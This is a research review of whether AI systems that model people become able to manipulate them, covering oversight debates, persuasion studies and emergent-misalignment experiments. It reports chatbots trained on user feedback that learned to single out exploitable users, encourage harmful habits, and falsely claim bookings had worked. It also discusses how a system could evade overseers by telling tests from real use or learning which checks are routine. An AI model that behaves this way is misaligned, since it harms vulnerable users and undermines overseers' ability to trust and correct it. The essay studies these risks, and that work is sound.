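In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said he was mainly concerned with the second kind of closeness. He still thought drift was a danger, but his argument now rested on what overseers can observe. He guessed that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system was trying to manipulate its overseers or taking part in amplification as intended.

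Garrabrant had given his reasoning earlier that month in the comments on *2019 review voting results*, which reported a vote on posts from the forum LessWrong. He wrote that the exact boundary between good and bad behaviour is very hard to draw, but that a rougher one would do if it excluded all the bad behaviour and included enough good behaviour to get humanity through the dangerous period. He suggested that thinking about better transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers might be enough. He accepted that the boundary would also exclude a lot of harmless thinking about people.

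A commenter named Eli suggested that good communication turns into "dark arts" persuasion by small steps, so there is no obvious place to stop. The boundary might be easier to see in a subject that doesn't involve people, because there tricking the judge looks very different from mastering the subject.

To illustrate what the boundary could achieve, suppose that a system attempts manipulation in one of every 1,000 runs, and that an alarm goes off when it models people. If the system designs transistors, the alarm might go off in 95% of the manipulative runs and 1% of the honest ones. Over 100,000 runs, it would go off 1,094 times, and people could check every case. About one in twelve, or 95, would be real attempts. If the system advises officials, the alarm would go off in all 100,000 runs and would be useless.

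The 95% may be optimistic. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI might divide the world into very different concepts from ours. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence people, even if it had that effect, and its concepts might be impossible to translate into human ones. An inspector would then be unable to make even the crude distinction between physics and people, let alone the finer one between helping and manipulating.

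Garrabrant's argument is therefore strongest if inspection tools are good enough to make the crude distinction but too weak to make the fine one. Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, and thought it plausible that nobody should build AI for such tasks. Manipulation was the only danger in the 2019 essay that he accepted without reservation. But he was much more optimistic about oversight. He expected it to draw on adversarial training (training a system on cases chosen to make it fail) and on searches for concepts inside the network, such as a "deception neuron". Overseers could also examine what the system would have done in other circumstances.

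This last method would work well on the simple transit system. Inspectors could describe thousands of imaginary officials to it and examine which messages it chooses for those for whom the clearest message is not the most persuasive. Those choices would reveal its objective. The method would be less reliable against a system that could tell imaginary officials from real ones and treat them differently, which a detailed human model might help it do.

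### A crime predictor and a loaded gun

One commenter on the 2019 essay said the claim about design space sounded like magical thinking. The commenter imagined Taylor, a data scientist in a police department where detectives waste time on crimes that never get solved. Taylor wants to train a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into the probability that the crime will be solved. The commenter asked whether anyone would advise Taylor to stop because the formula is too close to a system that attempts the perfect crime.

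A formula that predicts whether a burglary will be solved is not close to committing one. It produces one probability per case. To commit a crime, it would also need a way to generate possible crimes and carry one out, and an objective that favoured crimes unlikely to be solved. If a bug reversed its predictions, detectives would waste time on the most hopeless cases, but the formula would not become a criminal. Inspectors could easily tell the formula from a criminal because they could read every weight. A burglar might find the weights useful, since they indicate which burglaries go unsolved, but the formula itself cannot act on that information.

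The transit system can act on its information by comparing possible messages and sending the one that scores best. Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about AGI, which would have a far wider choice of actions. The commenter's example is a good reason to reject the claim that any accurate human model is close to manipulation, but it is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim about systems that use human models to choose what to do.

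John_Maxwell raises a related objection in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*. Yudkowsky had argued that a program which only produces plans is one line of code away from something dangerous, and is therefore likely to be dangerous in many ways itself. John_Maxwell found this shallow. He replied that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, but a causal model of the gun explains its dangers more specifically than that comparison does. For human models, such an explanation would have to cover what could cause the change of objective, such as training that rewards approval, and whether anyone would notice. Both matter more than the size of the change.

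### Reasoning about agents in general

A listener at the 2021 conversation asked Garrabrant where he would put decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An AI that understood agency might try to attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human, as long as they were some kind of agent. Garrabrant thought that reasoning about agents in general was scary, though less so than reasoning about people. The boundary he had described in the *2019 review voting results* comments excluded both kinds of reasoning. Shah agreed that reasoning about general agency should be excluded if anyone drew such a boundary.

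A system could begin to work out how to manipulate its judge using only a general theory of agents. If it knew that the judge had limited time, it could infer that the judge will check some things less carefully than others, and that flaws are least likely to be caught where checking is slow or difficult. It could not infer that human reviewers tend to skim appendices, or that a particular official is easily hurried by a deadline. To learn these things, it would need data about people, or enough chances to watch how its judges react.

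Garrabrant was more troubled by the possibility that any very capable system ends up reasoning about agents, even if it works only on science. If so, the boundary would exclude every system powerful enough to be worth building. He could imagine a system that only worked out how to divide up its own thinking, which is a little like being an agent, and he hoped this might be enough. But he said he was confused about which parts of agency a powerful system needs, and that the answer could doom a lot of plans.

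### Whether amplification and debate reward manipulation

*Thoughts on Human Models* ranked lower than its supporters had hoped in LessWrong's *2019 Review*, in which 88 people voted on 116 posts. One of Garrabrant's colleagues, who considered it one of the five or so most important posts on AI safety in five years, commented on the low ranking. The comment led to an argument between Garrabrant and Shah about whether avoiding incentives to manipulate people conflicts with the leading alignment methods.

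Shah wanted to avoid giving AI systems strong incentives to learn manipulation. He suggested developers could agree to use AI mainly for science and manufacturing, and to keep it out of marketing and recommendation. He thought this was compatible with amplification and debate, which can be applied to all kinds of tasks. Garrabrant could not think of a view of AI on which the two were compatible. He wondered whether Shah was considering only the system's task and ignoring the incentives inside the method. Shah said this was the closest of his guesses, but he didn't see what those incentives were. He pointed to amplification experiments in which a simple program replaced the human. He asked whether the system had any incentive to manipulate that program, and what would change if a human gave exactly the same feedback.

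Before answering, Garrabrant set out his general view. He thought that debate had more to do with manipulation than amplification did. Shah found the case against debate neither obviously right nor obviously wrong, and was more interested in amplification. The goal of amplification is a system $X$ that gives the same answers as a human $H$ who has $X$ as an assistant, which Garrabrant wrote as

$$X = \text{Amplify}^{H}(X).$$

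A process that searched directly for an $X$ with this property would have an incentive to manipulate the human. For example, it could adjust the assistant's advice until she answered yes to everything, which would make her answers very easy to match. Amplification instead keeps the assistant fixed during each round of copying, so the training does not directly reward advice that makes the human more predictable. Garrabrant thought some of this incentive might return over many rounds, but that it might be much weaker.

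Another of his arguments doesn't depend on that detail. Amplification rewards a system for predicting a human across a wide range of questions, and he considered prediction and manipulation very similar tasks. He wrote that the system therefore has an incentive to learn how to manipulate people, even if it has no incentive to do it.

In reply to Shah's question, Garrabrant said he thought the system in those experiments had no way to manipulate the program. He conceded that in practice nothing would change if a human gave the same feedback. He attributed this to the problems being simple enough to solve without much information about how people think.

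Shah replied that how much a system has to predict people depends mainly on its task. His later scale from 0 to 10 is based on this view. He also doubted that any method could make knowledge of people completely useless to an AI, because the fact that humans decided to build it is informative. Garrabrant's position is stronger when training includes process-level feedback, because that feedback contains information about people.

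Garrabrant had said he would change his mind if he came to believe either that amplification gives no incentive to predict humans in general, or that this incentive is "sufficiently far" from an incentive to manipulate them. Shah granted that many of the skills needed for prediction are also useful for manipulation, but didn't know what Garrabrant meant by "sufficiently far".

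## Experiments on how well AI systems model people and whether this helps them manipulate

Most experiments on how much predicting people helps AI systems manipulate them came after Garrabrant and Shah's exchange. Some measure how well AI systems predict what people think, say or choose. Others give a system more information about a person, or reward it for her approval, and measure how its influence over her changes. Nearly all the experiments use large language models.

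### Tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The best-known test of it is the Sally–Anne task for young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child passes by saying that Sally will look in the basket, where she wrongly believes the marble still is.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the debate about language models to Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of this kind without being trained for them. Critics then found that small changes to the stories could make the models fail, which *CogToM* (2026) takes as a sign of shallow pattern matching. If the box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble when she comes back, so a model that still answers "the basket" has recognised the story without working out what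 Sally can see. The bibliography of *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) lists one paper called "LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks" and another called "Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks". Both titles could be accurate, since a model can do well on the usual versions of a test and badly on unusual ones.

Newer tests are designed to rule out recognition. *CogToM* has more than 8,000 items across 46 types of task, and performance varied considerably among the 22 models tested, which included GPT-5.1. The survey describes another test on which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

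Another criticism in the survey, which does not depend on the age of the models, is that a model can give the right answer about someone's beliefs but not use it when dealing with her. For manipulation, using the answer matters more than giving it. Being able to report that an official is in a hurry does not help a system manipulate her unless it also changes what it writes to her.

### Inferring facts and predicting choices

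Language models can also infer facts that people have not stated. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer a writer's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary text. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, describes this result and finds that only 5.8% of published work deals with such indirect inference. Models can draw similar conclusions from images. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), the information they gather can build up over repeated conversations. A chatbot may therefore end up with a profile that the user never provided.

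In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the records of about 60,000 people, who had made more than 10 million choices in 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and learning. Given a description of the experiment and a person's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

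Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose records they had kept out of its training. It assigned a probability of about 64% (a geometric average) to the option the person chose, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised models from the psychology literature. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on experiments unlike those in its training data, though sometimes only slightly. In an experiment on logical reasoning, it assigned an average probability of only 19% to the person's actual answer, compared with 15% for Llama.

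Centaur's skill is specific to people. In four economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial player with matching statistics. However, it was mostly predicting simple laboratory choices, and it could use the same person's earlier choices to do so. Predicting how a particular official will react to a transit plan is a very different task.

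### Copies of particular people

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as a particular person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues made twins of about 1,000 people by giving a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. Both the people and their twins answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and the researchers compared their answers. People don't always answer the same way twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeated two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and her twin gets 68% of them right, the twin scores 0.85.

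*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins based on interviews scored 0.83 on this scale, and that adding survey answers raised the score to 0.86. Twins that had only demographic details, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so the interview added 0.09. The twins did about as well on a personality questionnaire (0.80) but worse on economic games (0.66), which measure what people do more than what they say about themselves.

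In a larger comparison, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any information about the person. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

A model's predictions can easily have high accuracy but a low correlation with people's actual answers. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts agreement for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it cannot tell one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern when models predicted people's personality scores. Many of the models stayed close to the average person. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only to a limited extent.

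Longer descriptions of a person do not always help either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared a model's answers with surveys of people in South Korea. With no description of the respondent, the model's figures were off by 41 percentage points on average. Telling it to answer as a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding four demographic facts reduced it to 30. When a full life story was added as well, the gap was 31 points.

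These models seem to contain a lot of information about people in general, some about groups, and little about individuals. But a manipulator may need only one fact about its target, such as whether she tends to take a chatbot's advice.

### Training that singled out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns when developers train it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated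 the process with new conversations.

They did this in four settings, each of which gave the model some reason to behave badly.

| Setting | Why bad behaviour earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Users wanted support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking tickets | The booking tool failed, and users could not see this but disliked hearing about errors | To claim that the booking had worked, or to put users off booking |
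| Advice on a risky action | Users who took the action enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although its safety training had mostly prevented them at first. Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large, learned them too.

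In this first experiment, every user gave exploitable feedback. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a chatbot poorly for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who rewarded encouragement with users who rewarded sound advice. The model received notes describing the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

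Invented ratings show why training favours encouraging only exploitable users. Suppose encouragement gets a rating of 9 from an exploitable user and 2 from anyone else, while sound advice gets 5 from an exploitable user and 7 from anyone else. If 2% of users are exploitable, a model that gives everyone sound advice averages 6.96, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the exploitable users and gives everyone else sound advice averages 7.04. It doesn't need to identify them with certainty, because encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever the chance that a user is exploitable is above about 56%.

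Notes that call someone gullible make targeting easy, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious clues, this time with equal numbers of exploitable and other users. In one version, they removed the notes and made the two groups' messages hard to tell apart. The model had difficulty distinguishing the groups after one message but did so easily after two. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

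In a third version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes contained the word "gullible". Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the model more careful.

The colour experiment supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about drift, because nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, and training for approval was enough to make it exploit users through a harmless fact about them. But the experiment weakens another part of their argument, because a liking for red reveals little about a user's psychology. If such a simple human model is enough for targeting, keeping detailed psychology out of a system would not prevent it. Williams and colleagues also did not test whether a system with a more accurate model of users would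 have manipulated them more effectively.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another AI to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to spot.

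The targeted behaviour was also hard to detect afterwards. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed, and when 2% of users were exploitable they did not change at all. Checking a random sample would not be much more reliable, since at that rate a reviewer who read 100 conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with an exploitable user. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

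These experiments involved no real people, and some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. They show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users. Williams and colleagues note that targeting would be difficult when companies pay people to rate replies, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. This is some support for keeping information about judges away from the system they judge.

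### Whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive

Experiments with real people have mostly measured persuasion in general, not manipulation alone. Early results disagreed on whether using personal data makes messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile, based on seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended their finding that tailoring political messages to demographic details made no difference, though they expected that other models or methods might do better.

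Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied live debates rather than single messages. In their experiment, 900 people each debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

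In the result that attracted attention, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without any. This figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

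Dividing GPT-4's result with personal data (1.812) by its result without the data (1.219) gives the effect of the data alone, an estimated increase of about 49% in the odds of greater agreement. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. If a participant had a 50% chance of ending up in greater agreement with GPT-4 when it had no data, the estimate implies a 60% chance when it did, with an interval of 49% to 69%. The study is therefore compatible with personal data having a large benefit or none.

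*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly presents 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It also describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but there is little evidence for one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that had personalised its messages.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues separated the possible causes in a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

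Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, they trained models on conversations that included such data along with nine facts such as age and party, and they used the data to help pick the most persuasive reply. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. They report an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, so personal data increased persuasion by about 5%, less than several other changes did.

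| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model of what persuades people (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

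The two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest. Salvi and colleagues' interval is so wide that it includes both a negligible effect and a large one, while Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure a small effect precisely. The settings also differed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and a persuader with so little space might gain more from choosing the right argument, though neither study tested this. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also suggests that results may differ because researchers use personal data in different ways.

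*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with appeals tailored to the reader and appeals tailored to a different sort of person. The mismatched appeals consistently did worst. The well-matched appeals raised more money than the generic ones in only one of the two studies. Digital twins capture individuals poorly, so a persuader that relied on a detailed but inaccurate profile might do worse than one with no profile.

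All of these experiments measured what a profile added to a system that had already learned about people from their writing and could learn more from what the participant wrote during the conversation. No group talked with a system that knew nothing about people, so the results don't show that human models contribute little to persuasion.

The fourth row of the table is more relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the predictor picked the most promising. The predictor is a human model with influence as its objective, much like the function that chose messages for the transit official. Selecting replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B,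 from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. For models that companies had already trained extensively, it added only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

At least for the weaker systems, a model of what persuades people in general therefore increased persuasion more than facts about the particular person did. Across the open models, the same selection method also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, though no one had instructed the models to be inaccurate.

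### Persuasion by volume of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, so the whole benefit of personal data was equivalent to one or two more claims. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

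When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

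*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them.

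The researchers also gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its replies from about 294 words to 55 and its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Sensitivity to the listener did not help the human persuaders close the gap. Many of them said they had relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values, and they were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

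This explanation may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive.

Conversations with chatbots can change people's support for political candidates and how much they give to charity. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

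Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. These were paid studies, so participants had a reason to keep talking for ten minutes or more.

Persuading someone with a long list of accurate facts is not manipulation by most definitions, but participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. For an overseer who relies on a system's explanations, this may be a greater danger than any profile the system has of her. The system could win her approval by making more claims than she has time to check, using only the general knowledge that people find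 a large number of claims convincing.

### Manipulation with an assigned goal

Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate manipulation from persuasion in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, finance or health after either talking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or reading a set of one-sided information cards. The model's covert goal was to steer the participant towards one of the options. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

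Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much participants' beliefs and decisions changed. More frequent use of the techniques did not reliably predict larger changes, and the results differed between subject areas and countries. Counting manipulative techniques in a system's output is therefore not enough to measure its influence. A system could also have a large effect while using few of these techniques.

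In all of the experiments with real people, researchers told the model which opinion to argue for, whom to talk to and when to stop. A system with its own aims would make these decisions itself, and it could stay silent whenever an attempt looked too risky. It might also influence people in a series of small ways instead of causing one large change of mind that somebody would notice. The model that Williams and colleagues trained comes closest to this because it picked its own targets, but its aim was only to earn good ratings from simulated users.

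The participants were also strangers to the AI, and few spoke with it for more than 15 minutes. An overseer might work with the same system for months, and it could learn which of her checks are thorough and which are routine. None of these experiments directly tested Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. A direct test would give a system a hidden objective, vary how much it knows about the person who reviews its work, and count how often the reviewer catches it pursuing that objective.

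## Errors and threats that exploit a record of what people value

An AI system's knowledge of people can make it more dangerous even if nobody rewards it for influencing anyone. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an ordinary programming error could create this danger. A bug can change how a system's behaviour depends on what it knows, but it cannot make the system act on people's preferences if the system has no information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, because a system can aim at what people find worst only if it has information about what that is. They do not claim that human models make bugs more common.

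### A reversed sign

Suppose developers want an AI to do one limited job, but mistakenly build it to pursue an objective without limit and also reverse the objective's sign. If the objective counts solved puzzles, the system works to keep puzzles unsolved. It might still do terrible damage if it took resources that people need, but their suffering would be a side effect.

Now suppose the objective measures how well the world satisfies human preferences. It might score a flourishing world at 100, extinction at -1,000 and endless torment for everyone at -1,000,000. If the sign is reversed, torment scores highest, and the system aims for it.

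An essay on the website Reducing Suffering calls this a near miss, meaning an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds. The more precisely people specify their values, the worse the reversed result. A system taught to care about insects, for example, will torment insects too. The essay compares this to an email from the 2016 US presidential election, when a mistaken reply did more harm than gibberish would have. An aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked the IT staff whether a security warning was real. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email" and later explained that he had meant to type "illegitimate". The warning came from hackers, who got into Podesta's account.

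### The GPT-2 incident

OpenAI made a sign error of this kind in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive and happy tone. The reward model learned from people's choices of the best of four continuations.

Training for a high score alone tends to ruin the writing. One version, which Ziegler and colleagues trained on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model's way of writing:

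$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a continuation, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training would write it, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model would. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too. They do not give the faulty formula, but their description makes sense if one reversal applied to all of $R$ and the other to the penalty inside it. Reversing the whole formula gives $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which rewards low scores but also text that the original model would almost never write. Reversing the penalty as well gives $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which rewards low scores and keeps the text close to ordinary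 English.

| What the bug reverses | What training favours | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High scores and ordinary English | Cheerful, readable text |
| The penalty only | High scores and unusual text | Gibberish |
| The whole formula | Low scores and unusual text | Gibberish |
| The whole formula and the penalty inside it | Low scores and ordinary English | Readable text of the kind people rated worst |

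Suppose the original model writes sexually explicit text 1% of the time, and that this text scores -4 while everything else scores 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, ideal training without the bug multiplies each continuation's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so explicit text falls to about three in a million. With both signs reversed, the multiplier is $e^{-r/\beta}$, and explicit text rises to 97%. A piece of gibberish that the original model would write once in a trillion tries is still extremely rare, even if it also scores -4.

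The raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, even if it was cheerful. The rule was meant to keep such text out, but the reversed training rewarded the lowest-rated text most. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad", and suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord that would have let any rater stop the training.

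The incident shows that the mechanism Kumar and Garrabrant describe is real, since the bug made the model produce what the raters had said they disliked most. However, the output was maximally bad only by the standards of a story-writing task, and anyone who read a few samples could have spotted the problem. A similar bug would cause a catastrophe only if it affected a system that held a much fuller record of human values and could act on it before anyone intervened.

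### Emergent misalignment

Faulty training can also have wide effects when no sign changes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw, as they report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

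Some evidence suggests that the effect depends on what the model already knows about people. A model that had learned only programming could not have praised the Nazis. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant, so the effect does not require safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

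But this is not a reversal of the model's values. A full reversal should make nearly all answers misaligned, whereas only a fifth of GPT-4o's were, and the retrained models usually still refused openly harmful requests. The intention that the training examples imply seems to be what matters, since the same code did not cause similar misalignment when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. In follow-up work that Betley and colleagues review, training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity in the network that then appeared on unrelated questions. The model may therefore be generalising from the flawed code to the sort of character who would write it.

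Training data can make a model misaligned even when it contains nothing that a person would recognise as sinister. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue 14,927 number sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Training another model on these sequences made some of its answers misaligned, especially when the questions resembled the training examples in format. The numbers' associations for people seemed to explain this result. But a 2026 follow-up, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, banned 34 numbers with bad associations from sequences written by a misaligned GPT-4.1, and found that the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

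Researchers still disagree about the cause and size of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations that rely on subjectively defined changes to a network's internal activity, including those based on personas. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment considerably more brittle than earlier work had implied, and attributed it partly to quirks of the training data and the choice of tests. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate varies substantially between judges scoring the same answers and doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

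The main weakness of this evidence as a test of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is that the weaker models knew less about everything, including people. A better test would compare two equally capable models, only one of which had learned much about human values. The existing experiments suggest that a fault in one narrow area can lead a model to draw on its wider knowledge of bad behaviour, but not that it makes the model seek the worst outcome it can represent.

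### Threats against an agent's values

A system can be vulnerable even when its values are correct. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that if an AI cares about what people value, outsiders can threaten those things to control it. Suppose an outsider demands computing power that the AI values at 10 and threatens, if the AI refuses, to cause harm it values at -1,000. If the AI compares only expected losses, it will comply whenever it thinks the threat has more than a 1% chance of being real. The same threat would have no effect on an AI that cared only about puzzles, unless the harm disrupted its puzzles.

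An AI is vulnerable to threats against people's values only if it cares about those values as well as knowing them. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky connects this vulnerability with the reversed-sign error. If $V$ is an exact measure of human values, the most effective threat against an AI that maximises $V$ is to bring about the lowest possible value of $V$, which is also the aim of an AI with its sign reversed. Extortion could therefore make that outcome more likely, because it gives someone a reason to prepare for it. An AI that reliably ignored threats would remove that reason, but its developers might not be certain that they had built one.

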